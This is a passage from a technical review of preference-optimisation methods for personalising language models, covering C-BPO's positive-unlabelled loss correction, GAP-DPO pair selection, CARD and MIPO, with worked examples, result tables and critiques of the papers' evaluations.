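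GPA-FT is the only one of these methods to train on a preference objective. It keeps the DPO loss unchanged and uses the comparison between groups to determine what the model learns to prefer and reject. DPL, DRP and GPA-CT change only the prompt, and GLASS changes the activations without any training. DEP and CoPersona do train, but their loss only raises the probability of text that the user wrote. Other users' texts help identify what is unusual, but the loss does not make responses typical of those users less probable. C-BPO uses negative examples to make such responses less probable for individual users.

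Mondal and colleagues compared GPA with an unmodified Llama-3-8B and with a "static" version that first predicted each group's preferences and then followed them. GPT-4o judged the answers while role-playing as a member of the group. The table shows the percentages of wins and losses; the rest were ties.

| Group | GPA-CT vs unmodified | GPA-FT vs unmodified | GPA-CT vs static | GPA-FT vs static |
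|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice programmers | 65.8 / 25.0 | 71.3 / 25.9 | 56.4 / 37.4 | 66.9 / 32.2 |
| Expert programmers | 57.1 / 42.0 | 53.2 / 40.6 | 57.4 / 41.5 | 59.7 / 39.8 |
| Writers in the US | 45.5 / 53.5 | 55.0 / 26.5 | 67.0 / 31.0 | 85.0 / 14.5 |
| Writers in China | 58.5 / 23.9 | 55.2 / 20.8 | 52.1 / 32.3 | 28.2 / 54.9 |

The static version is the more informative baseline, because comparing against it shows whether observed differences are more useful than a model's assumptions about a group. GPA-CT won more often than it lost in all four groups. GPA-FT did much better than the static version for American writers and much worse for Chinese writers, probably because it had 8,000 conversations from the American group and only 800 from the Chinese group. When data is scarce, putting the rubric in the prompt seems safer than training on it.

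Using GPT-4o as the judge is a weakness, because it also wrote the rubrics and its judgements may reflect the same assumptions about what a novice or a Chinese writer wants. Training also apparently improved the models' answers in general, which may explain some of GPA-FT's wins over the unmodified model. On Arena-Hard, a general test of instruction following, all four fine-tuned models won more often than they lost against the unmodified one, by 4 to 10 percentage points. Giving novices' questions to both the novice and the expert model would show how much of the improvement was specific to the group.

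## Training against other users' data without penalising what users share

C-BPO, by Ma and colleagues, trains an adapter for a target user with that user's texts as positive examples and texts by other, auxiliary users as negative ones. It uses a corrected form of the BCO loss. BCO doesn't need paired responses, so C-BPO can contrast a journalist's headlines with those that other journalists wrote for other articles. By default, it randomly draws as many auxiliary texts as the target user has written.

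### How plain training penalises shared traits

A thumbs-down in this scheme reflects only who wrote the text. Another journalist's headline may be short, accurate and well phrased, and the target user might easily have written it. Ma and colleagues call this problem preference overlap. The overlap includes knowledge of the task, such as how long a headline should be, and tastes that a community shares, such as a liking for puns.

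Suppose a target user's headline has an implicit reward of 1, an auxiliary user's headline has a reward of 0.5, and the reference point δ is 0. BCO's loss is:

−log σ(1) − log σ(−0.5) = 0.313 + 0.974 = 1.287

The gradient raises the target reward with weight σ(−1) = 0.27 and lowers the auxiliary reward with weight σ(0.5) = 0.62. If both headlines are short, and shortness adds equally to both rewards, the gradient pushes the model towards short headlines with weight 0.27 and away from them with weight 0.62. The model learns to write longer headlines, although the target user writes short ones. KTO's weights would be 0.20 and 0.24, so it would also push the model towards longer headlines, but more weakly.

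### Treating other users' texts as unlabelled

Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier without confirmed negative examples, using some positive examples and an unlabelled mix of positives and negatives. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives online advertising as an example. A click shows that an ad interested someone, but an ad the person didn't click may have interested them too.

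C-BPO treats the target user's texts as the positives and auxiliary users' texts as the unlabelled set. Suppose a share α of the auxiliary texts are of the kind the target user would write, and the rest are true negatives. (This α is unrelated to the contrast strength in CoPE.) If R⁻ is the average thumbs-down loss on a set of texts, then:

R⁻(auxiliary) = α R⁻(target) + (1 − α) R⁻(negative)

The target user's own texts can stand in for the positives among the auxiliary texts because the method assumes that both have the same distribution. Rearranging gives the loss on the true negatives, which the developer cannot observe, in terms of two losses that the developer can calculate:

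(1 − α) R⁻(negative) = R⁻(auxiliary) − α R⁻(target)

Suppose the target user might have written four of ten auxiliary headlines. Those four have an average thumbs-down loss of 1.3 and the other six average 0.7, so the average over all ten is 0.94. If the target user's own headlines also average 1.3, subtracting 0.4 × 1.3 from 0.94 leaves 0.42, and dividing by 0.6 recovers the 0.7 without anyone having to know which four headlines were the positives.

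The derivation relies on the "selected completely at random" (SCAR) assumption. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) states that SCAR requires labelled and unlabelled positives to have the same distribution of features. In a medical study, this means that diagnosed patients are typical of everyone with the disease, including undiagnosed people in the comparison group. For C-BPO, it means that the target user's texts are typical of the auxiliary texts that the target user could have written.

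### The corrected loss

Substituting this estimate into BCO's loss, and preventing it from going below zero, gives the C-BPO loss:

L = R⁺(target) + max{0, R⁻(auxiliary) − α R⁻(target)} / (1 − α)

R⁺(target) is the average thumbs-up loss on the target user's texts. With α = 0, this is the ordinary BCO loss. In the example above, the thumbs-down loss for the target user's headline would be −log σ(−1) = 1.313, so the C-BPO loss is:

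α = 0.4: 0.313 + (0.974 − 0.4 × 1.313)/0.6 = 1.06
α = 0.8: 0.313 + max{0, 0.974 − 0.8 × 1.313}/0.2 = 0.313

A smaller loss doesn't by itself mean better training, so the pushes matter too. At α = 0.4, the correction increases the upward push on the target reward from 0.27 to 0.76 and the downward push on the auxiliary reward from 0.62 to 1.04. It helps because the upward push grows by more, which reduces the net push against short headlines from 0.35 to 0.28. At α = 0.8, the negative term is zero, so C-BPO only raises the target user's headline, with a push of 0.27 in favour of short headlines.

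The clamp at zero comes from *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017). An estimate of the loss on true negatives from limited data can fall below zero, even though the loss itself can't. Without the clamp, the model could keep lowering its loss by raising the rewards of the target user's texts, because the subtracted term grows with them. With a target reward of 5 and an auxiliary reward of 0, the loss at α = 0.4 would be −2.2.

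Kiryo and colleagues demonstrated this by training a network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabelled images. Without the clamp, the training loss became negative, and the test loss was higher than for a network trained on 100 positives and 50 confirmed negatives. With the clamp, the test loss was the lowest of the three. A personal adapter runs a similar risk, since a single rank-8 LoRA update to a large weight matrix has about 240 weights for each headline the average target user has in the headline task. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) still builds on this estimator, with changes intended to improve it when positives in the unlabelled set are hard to separate from negatives.

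The clamp also limits how far C-BPO pushes users apart. Suppose all the target user's texts have one reward, all auxiliary texts have another, and δ is halfway between them. The negative term disappears once the gap between the rewards reaches about 1.9 at α = 0.25, or 0.3 at α = 0.8. From then on, C-BPO only raises the probability of the target user's texts. When the estimate for a batch is negative, C-BPO's formula drops the term, while Kiryo and colleagues' algorithm takes a step that raises the estimate again.

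### Keeping the reference point stable

Setting δ to 0 in the example overstated how much BCO usually penalises shared traits. BCO normally sets δ halfway between the average rewards, here at 0.75, where the upward and downward pushes are both 0.44 and so cancel for a trait that adds equally to both rewards. With the same δ and α = 0.4, C-BPO's pushes are 0.81 up and 0.73 down, so it slightly favours the shared trait. But if δ falls below the midpoint, the downward push grows and the upward push shrinks, and BCO penalises shared traits again.

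Ma and colleagues expect this drift when a batch contains many more auxiliary texts than target texts. If two target texts have an average reward of 1 and six auxiliary texts average 0.5, the average over all eight is 0.625, below the midpoint of 0.75 between the two sets' averages. C-BPO therefore keeps a separate exponential moving average for each set and places δ halfway between them. After each batch, each moving average moves a fraction of the way towards the new batch's average for that set. If the fraction is 0.1, a moving average of 1.0 becomes 1.1 after a batch that averages 2.0.

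This criticism applies to versions of BCO that average the whole batch together. But the formula Ma and colleagues give for BCO's δ takes the midpoint of two separate averages, which wouldn't drift in this way.

### Estimating the overlap

C-BPO needs a value for α before training starts. Ma and colleagues adapt a method that Elkan and Noto published in 2008. They convert all the texts to embeddings and train a classifier to estimate the probability that a text belongs to the target user. They then calculate:

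α = (average score on auxiliary texts) / (average score on held-out target texts)

If auxiliary texts score 0.2 on average and held-out target texts score 0.8, α is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The division is needed because even the target user's texts don't all score 1. Bekker and Davis explain that, under SCAR, the probability that an example has a label is a constant multiple of the probability that it is positive. The average score on held-out target texts estimates that constant.

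Bekker and Davis also warn that positive and unlabelled data cannot determine the share of positives without further assumptions. Elkan and Noto's method relies on the strongest of these, that positives and negatives don't overlap at all. That assumption suits C-BPO poorly, because its negatives can still share most of their features with the target user's texts.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose the target user ends half of their headlines with "(PHOTOS)", and other authors do so 5% of the time. If a share α of the other authors' headlines were of the target user's kind, half of that share would have the tag, so α could be at most 0.10. An ideal classifier that saw only the tag and was trained on equal numbers of headlines from each group would give the target user's headlines an average score of 0.63 and the others 0.37. The estimate of α would then be 0.60.

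The estimate can also be too low for C-BPO's purpose, because it measures how hard it is to tell users apart, which can differ greatly from how much they share. If the target user writes emails about beekeeping and the auxiliary users write about tax, a classifier could separate them almost perfectly by subject. With average scores of 0.02 and 0.98, α would be 0.02, and C-BPO would be nearly the same as BCO, even though all these emails share grammar and politeness. The estimate came close to the best value of α in Ma and colleagues' sensitivity test, so it may still be a useful starting point for tuning.

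### Whether other users' texts form a mixture

The derivation assumes that some auxiliary texts are positives, although the target user wrote none of them. In C-BPO, positives and unlabelled examples come from separate samples. For this setting, *Single-sample versus case-control sampling scheme for Positive Unlabeled data* (2023) assumes that the unlabelled sample represents the general population, including positives. In a medical study, for example, the comparison group may include people who have the disease.

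Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the histories are disjoint and argue that the mixture is among features instead. They describe each text's representation as a general part plus an author-specific part. They reason that, because both sets contain the general part, subtracting α R⁻(target) "precisely offsets" the penalty on it. They offer this as an interpretation and do not prove it.

This argument wrongly treats a sum of parts as a mixture. In a mixture, each auxiliary text is either a positive or a negative, but Ma and colleagues describe every auxiliary text as partly general and partly specific, so the equation for R⁻(auxiliary) doesn't follow. The subtracted term also doesn't exactly offset the push against shared traits. In the example with δ = 0 and α = 0.4, it pushes towards those traits by 0.4 × 0.73 = 0.29, before the division by 0.6, while the auxiliary headline pushes against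 them by 0.62.

The correction can even increase the penalty on a trait that the target user likes. Suppose 60% of the target user's headlines contain a pun, compared with 80% of other authors' headlines. With α = 0.4, the method estimates that (0.80 − 0.4 × 0.60)/0.6 = 93% of the true negatives contain puns. An ideal C-BPO classifier would then penalise puns more than an ideal BCO classifier, because it would compare the target user's 60% with 93% instead of 80%. Until the clamp takes effect, subtracting part of the target distribution exaggerates every difference in frequency between the target user and the others.

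If SCAR did hold, then with unlimited data the correction would mainly change the size of the rewards. Bekker and Davis note that under SCAR, a classifier that treats every unlabelled example as negative still ranks examples in the right order. Plain BCO would therefore already rank texts by how typical they are of the target user. Take a text that the target user is ten times as likely to produce as the true negatives are. With α = 0.4, its ideal reward above δ is 0.78 under BCO and 2.30 under C-BPO. The size of the reward matters for a language model because it determines how much more probable the text becomes.

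*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) addresses how to check SCAR from data, but Ma and colleagues report no such check. One could also test the mixture assumption by showing target users a sample of auxiliary texts and asking which they could have written. As it stands, α is better understood as a setting for how strongly C-BPO favours the target user's texts than as a measured share, so the case for the method has to depend on its results.

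### Results on five tasks

Ma and colleagues tested C-BPO with Mistral-7B on the same five tasks as CoPE. Each cell of the table gives ROUGE-1 and then ROUGE-L.

| Task | Task-trained model | OPPU | CoPE | KTO | BCO | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.357 / 0.204 | 0.378 / 0.218 | 0.392 / 0.239 | 0.370 / 0.229 | 0.373 / 0.231 | 0.398 / 0.269 |
| Product reviews | 0.289 / 0.122 | 0.319 / 0.134 | 0.335 / 0.146 | 0.298 / 0.126 | 0.315 / 0.132 | 0.353 / 0.154 |
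| Reddit posts | 0.253 / 0.107 | 0.278 / 0.112 | 0.281 / 0.120 | 0.269 / 0.109 | 0.272 / 0.112 | 0.291 / 0.118 |
| Headlines | 0.200 / 0.179 | 0.203 / 0.182 | 0.205 / 0.184 | 0.191 / 0.173 | 0.197 / 0.179 | 0.215 / 0.198 |
| Paper titles | 0.514 / 0.456 | 0.510 / 0.454 | 0.519 / 0.461 | 0.491 / 0.431 | 0.507 / 0.443 | 0.539 / 0.481 |

Without the correction, training against other users' texts mostly lowered scores. KTO scored below OPPU on nine of the ten measures and BCO did so on eight, though both beat OPPU on ROUGE-L for abstracts. Both methods used a learning rate at least ten times lower than OPPU's. This might explain why they improved less, but it can't explain why both did worse on paper titles than the task-trained model they started from.

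C-BPO had the highest score on nine of the ten measures. On the tenth, ROUGE-L for Reddit posts, CoPE scored 0.120 and C-BPO 0.118. C-BPO's ROUGE-L gain over OPPU ranged from 5% on Reddit posts to 23% on abstracts. Longer histories may have helped, since target users had an average of about 1,300 past abstracts but 260 Reddit posts. C-BPO also had the highest average ROUGE-L of the personalised methods when Ma and colleagues replaced Mistral with Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3-8B.

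Ma and colleagues probably copied their scores for OPPU and CoPE from Bu and colleagues, because the two sets match to the third decimal place on every task. If so, any difference in settings between the two papers would affect the comparison, including the strong repetition penalty that Bu and colleagues used with CoPE on the long tasks. Ma and colleagues also don't report how much the scores vary between training runs, which matters for gaps as small as the 0.002 on Reddit posts.

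The comparison with BCO is more informative, because both methods used the same training schedule and kind of data. C-BPO's ROUGE-L was higher on every task, by 0.006 on Reddit posts and by up to 0.038 on abstracts and titles. This is good evidence that the corrected loss works better than the plain one, but weaker evidence for the theory behind the correction, because C-BPO also gives the target user's texts more weight relative to other users' texts. Heavier weighting alone might produce the same gain. KTO already has adjustable weights for the two labels, and a version with a higher weight on the target user's texts would show whether the correction adds anything beyond that, but Ma and colleagues don't report one.

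Negative examples that nobody has judged also cause problems in other methods. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) paired each user's own response with a random sample from the base model, and reports that the results revealed a key limitation of standard preference optimisation. Random samples from a model have the same drawback as random texts by other people, because the target user may find either acceptable.

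### The effect on shared content

To check whether C-BPO protects what users have in common, Ma and colleagues chose a group of users whose texts had similar embeddings. They fine-tuned a model on the whole group and picked one member at random as the target user. They then trained personal versions of the model with BCO and C-BPO, using the other members' texts as the auxiliary data. Finally, they measured how much the log-probability of each word or word fragment in those texts had changed since the group training.

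BCO lowered these log-probabilities substantially, while C-BPO kept them higher and more stable. The changes that Ma and colleagues plotted lie between 0 and −0.25. A fall of 0.25 makes a single word 22% less probable, and these reductions compound over a text. If the log-probability of each word in a 20-word headline fell by 0.1, the whole headline would become 86% less probable.

Ma and colleagues conclude that C-BPO preserves shared knowledge and distinguishes the target user only by personal traits. The test supports the weaker claim that C-BPO suppresses auxiliary texts less than BCO does. Those texts contain the other authors' own habits as well as what the group shares, and a method that preserved only the shared part should still make those habits less probable. Little change across all the words could also mean that C-BPO hardly used the negative examples. This is quite possible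 when the users are similar, because α should then be high and the clamp removes the negative term early.

A more specific test would separate words the target user would also have chosen from words characteristic of other authors. If the protection is selective, training would lower the probability of the second set and leave the first unchanged. It would also help to include an adapter trained only on the target user's texts, since it might preserve the probability of the auxiliary texts just as well without using them.

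### Access to other people's writing

C-BPO needs a central collection of other users' raw texts, which Ma and colleagues list as a limitation. This rules it out where texts must stay on each person's device, including in federated learning, where devices train locally and share only model updates. Estimating α also requires embeddings of other users' texts.

CoPE needs other people's data only to train its generic model, but C-BPO needs their texts again for every new adapter. At the default ratio, training an adapter for the average target user in the headline task would require about 270 headlines by other authors. This matters little for published headlines, but a service that personalised emails would have to use some customers' private messages to train other customers' adapters.

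The adapter might also reveal which texts the developer used. Training against a text tends to lower its probability, so someone with a copy of an email could compare its probability with and without the adapter. An unusually large fall would suggest that the email was among the negative examples. C-BPO changes the probabilities of auxiliary texts less than BCO does, which might make their use harder to detect, but Ma and colleagues didn't test this. A developer could avoid using private messages by taking the auxiliary texts from public sources or from people who agreed to share them. C-BPO would then contrast the target user with those writers, who may differ from the service's other users in ways unrelated to the target user.

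## Choosing which users and which texts to contrast

C-BPO draws its auxiliary texts at random by default, but a developer could choose them more carefully. Users who write like the target user share more traits with that user, and training might wrongly penalise those traits. Users who write about entirely different subjects are easy to tell apart from the target user, but the model may learn little from their texts except the difference in subject. A developer can also have a model write the negative examples, which removes the need for other people's texts.

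### Near and far users

Ma and colleagues compared three ways of choosing auxiliary texts. They embedded the texts in users' histories and measured how far other users' texts were from the target user's. They then built three auxiliary sets with the same number of texts, one from the nearest users, one from the farthest and one from random users.

KTO and BCO scored much lower with near users than with random ones. Even with far users, both scored lower than OPPU, which trains only on the target user's own texts. C-BPO, which corrects for the overlap between users, improved results with all three sets of users, most of all with far users.

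Contrasting a user with a similar one can cancel most of training's effect on the target text, because training that changes the probability of one text tends to change the probability of similar texts in the same direction. Suppose this side effect is 90% as strong as the original push for a near text and 20% as strong for a far one. If training pushes the target text up and the auxiliary text down with equal strengths of 0.5, the net push on the target text is 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.05 with the near text and 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.40 with the far one. Training on the target text alone would give 0.5. The small remainder with a near text may be the most personal part, since it comes from what distinguishes two similar writers, but noise can easily outweigh it.

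The three sets in this experiment differ only in their auxiliary texts, so the experiment doesn't show that unusual people gain more from C-BPO than typical people do, although Ma and colleagues present it as a test of how a user's uniqueness affects personalisation. Testing that would require sorting the target users themselves by how far they are from everyone else, as Qiu and colleagues did for DPL.

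Distance between embeddings may also reflect subject more than style. Suppose an embedding has one number for subject and one for style, and the target user is at (0, 0). A user at (0.1, 0.5) writes about nearly the same subject in a different style and is 0.51 away. A user at (2.0, 0.1) writes about a different subject in nearly the same style and is 2.0 away. Choosing the farthest user would select the second, but contrasting their texts with the target user's would reveal almost nothing about the target user's style.

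A model could still raise its score by learning the user's subject. A journalist who covered elections in the past will probably cover them in the test articles too, so a model that favours election vocabulary will match more of the journalist's words. C-BPO's larger gain with far users could therefore come partly from subject. Choosing far users who write about the same subject would separate the effect of subject from that of other differences between users. DEP comes closer to this by comparing reviews of the same item.

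The best value of the correction coefficient α also depended on the group. It was higher for near users than for far ones, as one would expect if α reflects how much users share. BCO, which is roughly C-BPO with α set to zero, performed worse than supervised training even with far users. Far users therefore probably need some correction too.

But a high α also removes C-BPO's negative term early in training, so the best α may be higher for near users only because their texts are less useful as negative examples. Ma and colleagues checked their estimate of α against the best value only for random users.

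### How many auxiliary texts to use

Ma and colleagues also varied the amount of auxiliary data, using the 40 test users with the longest histories. They trained on different fractions of each user's history, with 0.5, 1 or 1.5 auxiliary texts for every target text.

When Ma and colleagues used less than half of the history, a ratio of 1.5 gave worse results than a ratio of 1. The larger ratio did better only when more of the target user's texts were available. They conclude that the correction needs enough target texts to anchor it.

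The C-BPO loss averages each set separately, so adding auxiliary texts doesn't directly give the negative term more weight, but it does leave fewer target texts in each batch. With a 1:1 ratio of auxiliary to target texts, a batch of 20 has ten target texts on average, and at 1.5:1 it has eight. C-BPO uses the target texts both to raise the user's reward and to estimate how much to subtract from the negative term, so having fewer makes both parts of the loss noisier.

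The reference point δ mattered most under the same conditions. C-BPO without separate moving averages for the two sets scored below OPPU when the ratio was 1.5 and there was little target data. The moving averages made less difference when there was plenty of target data.

"Short" is relative here. The average target user wrote 270 headlines, so half the history of one of these users is probably more than 135. For someone with far fewer texts, even a ratio of 1 might be too high.

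### Other users' texts or generated ones

*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* compares two sources of negative examples on Amazon book reviews, reviews by other people and reviews written by a language model. The paper tests DPO, CoPE, DICE and two versions of its own method, GAP-DPO. DICE samples several responses from the model and pairs those with the highest and lowest implicit rewards.

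| Method | ROUGE-1, other users' reviews | ROUGE-1, generated reviews | METEOR, other users' reviews | METEOR, generated reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.360 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.314 |
| CoPE | 0.333 | 0.341 | 0.273 | 0.311 |
| DICE | 0.302 | 0.339 | 0.245 | 0.242 |
| GAP-DPO, utility gap only | 0.377 | 0.383 | 0.339 | 0.301 |
| GAP-DPO, full rule | 0.375 | 0.386 | 0.344 | 0.299 |

The paper concludes that generated negatives can replace real ones and sometimes work better. This holds for ROUGE-1, where four of the five methods did better with generated text, but on METEOR four of the five did better with other users' reviews, so neither source is clearly better. METEOR gives much more weight to covering the user's words than to avoiding extra ones, so the higher METEOR scores may reflect longer reviews.

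OPPU scored 0.365 on ROUGE-1 in this comparison, so DPO did worse than supervised training whichever kind of negative it used. In the paper's main results, however, OPPU scored only 0.339 on the same dataset, which is below the 0.360 that DPO scored with other users' reviews as negatives. So whether contrasting with other users improved on supervised training depends on which OPPU score is right.

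CoPE and DICE may have done worse with real reviews because of how they choose among candidates. Both use the response with the lowest implicit reward as the rejected one. The paper argues that such responses are often so easy to separate from the preferred one that the model learns little from them. This could be a bigger problem with other people's reviews, which vary more in length, opinion and quality than several responses from one model.

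### Choosing pairs by their effect on the user's score

DPO training can lower the loss while making responses worse for the user. To address this, GAP-DPO assumes a utility q(y), which scores how well a response suits the user, and looks for pairs whose DPO update should raise the model's expected utility.

Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, which are the directions in which to change the model's weights to make each response more probable. Let z be the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. For one pair, a rough estimate of the direction that raises utility, and the direction of the DPO update, are:

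utility: q⁺g⁺ + q⁻g⁻
DPO: β σ(−z)(g⁺ − g⁻)

The inner product of the two estimates how much a small DPO step would improve the user's utility. If the gradients are perpendicular and both have squared length C, it simplifies to:

Cβ σ(−z)(q⁺ − q⁻)

(The full version also has weights that correct for sampling candidates from the reference model. GAP-DPO drops them on the assumption that the model hasn't moved far.)

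GAP-DPO generates ten candidates for each prompt and scores each one by ROUGE against the text the user wrote. It then picks the pair with the highest value of σ(−z)(q⁺ − q⁻) and trains on that pair with ordinary DPO. The simpler version omits σ(−z) and picks the pair with the largest utility gap, q⁺ − q⁻.

Suppose three candidates have ROUGE scores of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.15, and implicit rewards of 2.0, −1.5 and −1.0. The simpler version pairs the first with the third because their ROUGE scores differ most, by 0.25. But the model already ranks these two correctly by a margin of 3, so their value under the full rule is only 0.047 × 0.25 = 0.012. The full rule instead picks the second and third, whose scores differ by 0.20, because the model ranks them in the wrong order and their value is therefore higher, at 0.62 × 0.20 = 0.12.

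All implicit rewards are zero before preference training starts, so σ(−z) would be the same for every pair. GAP-DPO therefore takes z from an earlier or auxiliary model. In the paper's experiments, choosing new pairs after each pass through the data brought little benefit.

The assumption about equal gradient lengths matters more than the one about perpendicular gradients. If the lengths are equal, a correlation between the gradients shrinks the estimated improvement but can't make it negative, whereas unequal lengths can. For example, if q⁺ is 0.40, q⁻ is 0.25 and the rejected response's gradient has twice the squared length, the estimate is proportional to 0.40 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = −0.10. The rule would then choose a pair that, by this estimate, will do harm. This could happen when one candidate response is much longer than the other.

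The main experiments used Llama-2-7B, 50 users with long histories and generated negatives. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores.

| Method | Abstracts | Product reviews | Headlines | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-trained model | 0.367 | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
| OPPU | 0.375 | 0.460 | 0.227 | 0.339 |
| DPO | 0.249 | 0.327 | 0.164 | 0.332 |
| CoPE | 0.236 | 0.392 | 0.112 | 0.341 |
| DICE | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.196 | 0.339 |
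| GAP-DPO, utility gap only | 0.448 | 0.496 | 0.251 | 0.383 |
| GAP-DPO, full rule | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.264 | 0.386 |

Both versions of GAP-DPO beat every other method on all four tasks. The full rule was clearly better than the simpler one only on headlines, so most of the gain came from choosing pairs by utility and little from the gradient analysis behind σ(−z). CoPE did far worse than in Bu and colleagues' own tests, but the version tested here used only its way of choosing pairs, without its personal adapters.

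The comparison favours GAP-DPO because it was the only method that chose pairs using ROUGE as its utility, and ROUGE was also the test score. GAP-DPO also had the highest METEOR scores on abstracts, product reviews and headlines, which suggests the gain isn't limited to ROUGE. On books, though, plain DPO had the highest METEOR score, 0.314 compared with 0.299 for the full rule.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from personalisation. Except for OPPU, these methods trained one model for all users. Training a separate adapter for each user with GAP-DPO's full rule instead lowered ROUGE-1 from 0.448 to 0.391 on abstracts and from 0.264 to 0.242 on headlines. The paper suggests that each person's data is too limited and noisy for this kind of training. The shared model's higher scores could come partly from learning to write better abstracts and headlines for everyone.

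### Contrasting a user with their group

*CARD* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) generates the negative example with a model of the user's group. It clusters users by the embeddings of their histories and trains one adapter for each cluster on its members' texts. For each prompt in a user's history, the user's text is the preferred response and the group model's answer to the same prompt is the rejected one.

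Both responses answer the same prompt, so they cover the same subject, which avoids the problem of contrasting a beekeeper's emails with a tax lawyer's. The group model should also reproduce habits that the group's members share, such as a publication's "(PHOTOS)" tag. CoPE's generic model could fail to reproduce these habits.

CARD stores each user's preferences as a vector of 128 numbers. At each word, a shared matrix turns the model's internal state into 128 features, and CARD multiplies each feature by the matching number in the user's vector. A second shared matrix turns the result into adjustments to the scores of the most likely next words.

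Suppose there are only two features, with values of 0.6 and 0.2, and the user's vector is (1.5, −0.5). Multiplying these feature by feature gives 0.9 and −0.1. If the second matrix has weights of (1.0, 0.5) for "gonna" and (−0.5, 0) for "going", the adjustments are 0.85 and −0.45. At a strength of 1, these adjustments make "gonna" 3.7 times as likely relative to "going" as it was under the group model.

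CARD learns the vectors and the two matrices from the pairs, with this loss:

−log σ(log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻))

Here p is the probability of a response after the adjustments. This is like DPO with β = 1 and no reference model. The group model generated y⁻, so it will usually assign y⁻ a higher probability than the user's text. If the log-probabilities are −12 for y⁻ and −30 for the user's text, the pair has almost full weight at the start of training, whereas DPO would start every pair at half weight.

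With Qwen3-8B, CARD had the highest score on ten of twelve measures across six tasks. On headlines, its ROUGE-1 was 0.218, compared with 0.178 for the next-best method and 0.152 for OPPU. On paper titles, it scored 0.459, slightly below the 0.464 of a method that summarises the user's history as a soft prompt.

An ablation on headlines casts doubt on how well CARD's group model worked. On its own, it scored 0.148, barely above the 0.146 of the model with no personalisation. In Ma and colleagues' experiments with a different model, training on other users' headlines raised ROUGE-1 from 0.119 to 0.200. CARD's group model seems to have learned much less about matching journalists' wording, although human raters scored its headlines 73% higher than the unpersonalised ones. If the group model writes unlike any journalist in the group, the contrast will include traits that all the journalists share,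 as CoPE's contrast does.

The shared matrices could learn those common traits, because CARD trains them on all users' pairs. With only five past texts from each user, CARD scored about 0.216 on headlines, almost the same as with whole histories, which average about 205 headlines. Song and colleagues interpret this as efficient learning from little data, but it could also mean that most of the gain comes from the shared matrices.

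Texts written for the same prompt can still differ in content. Two reviews of one camera can praise different features, and a group model's review may be less accurate than one by the camera's owner. Song and colleagues' claim that the contrast isolates style is therefore too strong.

### Answers written for another user

Nam, Li and Jaques (2026), in *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, create both responses with the model they are training. Their method, MIPO (Mutual Information Preference Optimization), gives the model a prompt x and a context c, a written description of the user or what the user wants. The model's answer with the right context is the preferred response. The rejected response can come from one of three sources:

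- the same prompt with no context
- the same prompt with another user's context
- another example's preferred response, so that both the prompt and the context are different

MIPO then trains the model on these pairs with DPO. It needs no human judgements of the responses because it assumes that an answer written with the right context suits the user better.

In theory, this training rewards a response in proportion to:

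log π_ref(y|x, c) − log π_ref(y|x)

This is the pointwise mutual information between the response and the context, given the prompt. It measures how much more probable the response becomes when the model also receives the user's context. Nam and colleagues use the example of two users, one with a PhD in mathematics and one in seventh grade, who give the prompt "Explain random variables". Suppose an answer using measure theory has a log-probability of −60 with the PhD user's context and −75 without it, so it scores 15 for that user. An answer about coin tosses, at −70 with the context and −62 without it, scores −8. A definition that is equally probable either way scores zero.

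A trait that suits everyone therefore gets no reward or penalty, which is also the aim of C-BPO's correction. This result depends on treating the model's answer without a context as an average of its answers for all users, as Nam and colleagues do. A real model may have a default style that suits none of them. In that case, like CoPE's negatives, the missing-context negative contrasts users with the model instead of with each other.

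In MIPO, keeping the prompt the same and changing only the user context worked better than taking the negative response from a different example. The improvement was 1.3% to 13% with another user's context and 3% to 30% with no context. When the prompts differ, the model can tell the two responses apart by subject without learning as much about what the context changes. This result doesn't apply directly to C-BPO, which scores each auxiliary text as an answer to its own prompt, whereas MIPO scores the mismatched response as an answer to the wrong one.

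The negative also has to be plausible text. Replacing the rejected responses with random character strings of the same length didn't match MIPO's gains, although the strings were easy to distinguish from the preferred responses. Pairing each preferred response with more negatives improved results further.

Nam and colleagues tested MIPO on PRISM by having a larger language model compare MIPO's answers with the responses participants had chosen. The table gives win rates in per cent, including ties.

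| Model | Context in the prompt | Supervised training on preferred responses | MIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 72.2 | 69.8 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.8 | 78.5 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.2 | 35.1 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 44.7 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3 | 56.7 | 58.8 |

Supervised training on the model's own answers lowered the win rate for four of the five models, so MIPO's gains came mainly from the contrast. The gains nearly disappeared for the 7-billion-parameter model. However, on another benchmark, four judges preferred, in 54% to 62% of comparisons, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with MIPO to the same model given only the context. The table slightly overstates MIPO's gains because it reports the best result from the different kinds of negatives.

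PRISM has no written contexts, so GPT-4o inferred them from the responses that participants chose and rejected, for both the training and test data. The test therefore measures whether a model follows a description of what someone wants, not whether it can work out those preferences from the user's history, which is what C-BPO and CARD try to do. MIPO would still be useful for a system that already has a written profile of each user.

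### A procedure for choosing the comparison

These experiments used different models, users and scores, so they can't establish one best comparison group. They do suggest an order in which to try the options:

1. Train on the target user's texts alone and score the result on texts held back from training. KTO and BCO failed to beat this baseline even with far users, so a developer shouldn't assume that adding other users will help.

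2. Look for other people's responses to the same prompt, such as reviews of the same product. MIPO did worse when the prompts differed. If such responses exist, compare them with generated ones, since the results on book reviews favoured different sources depending on the score.

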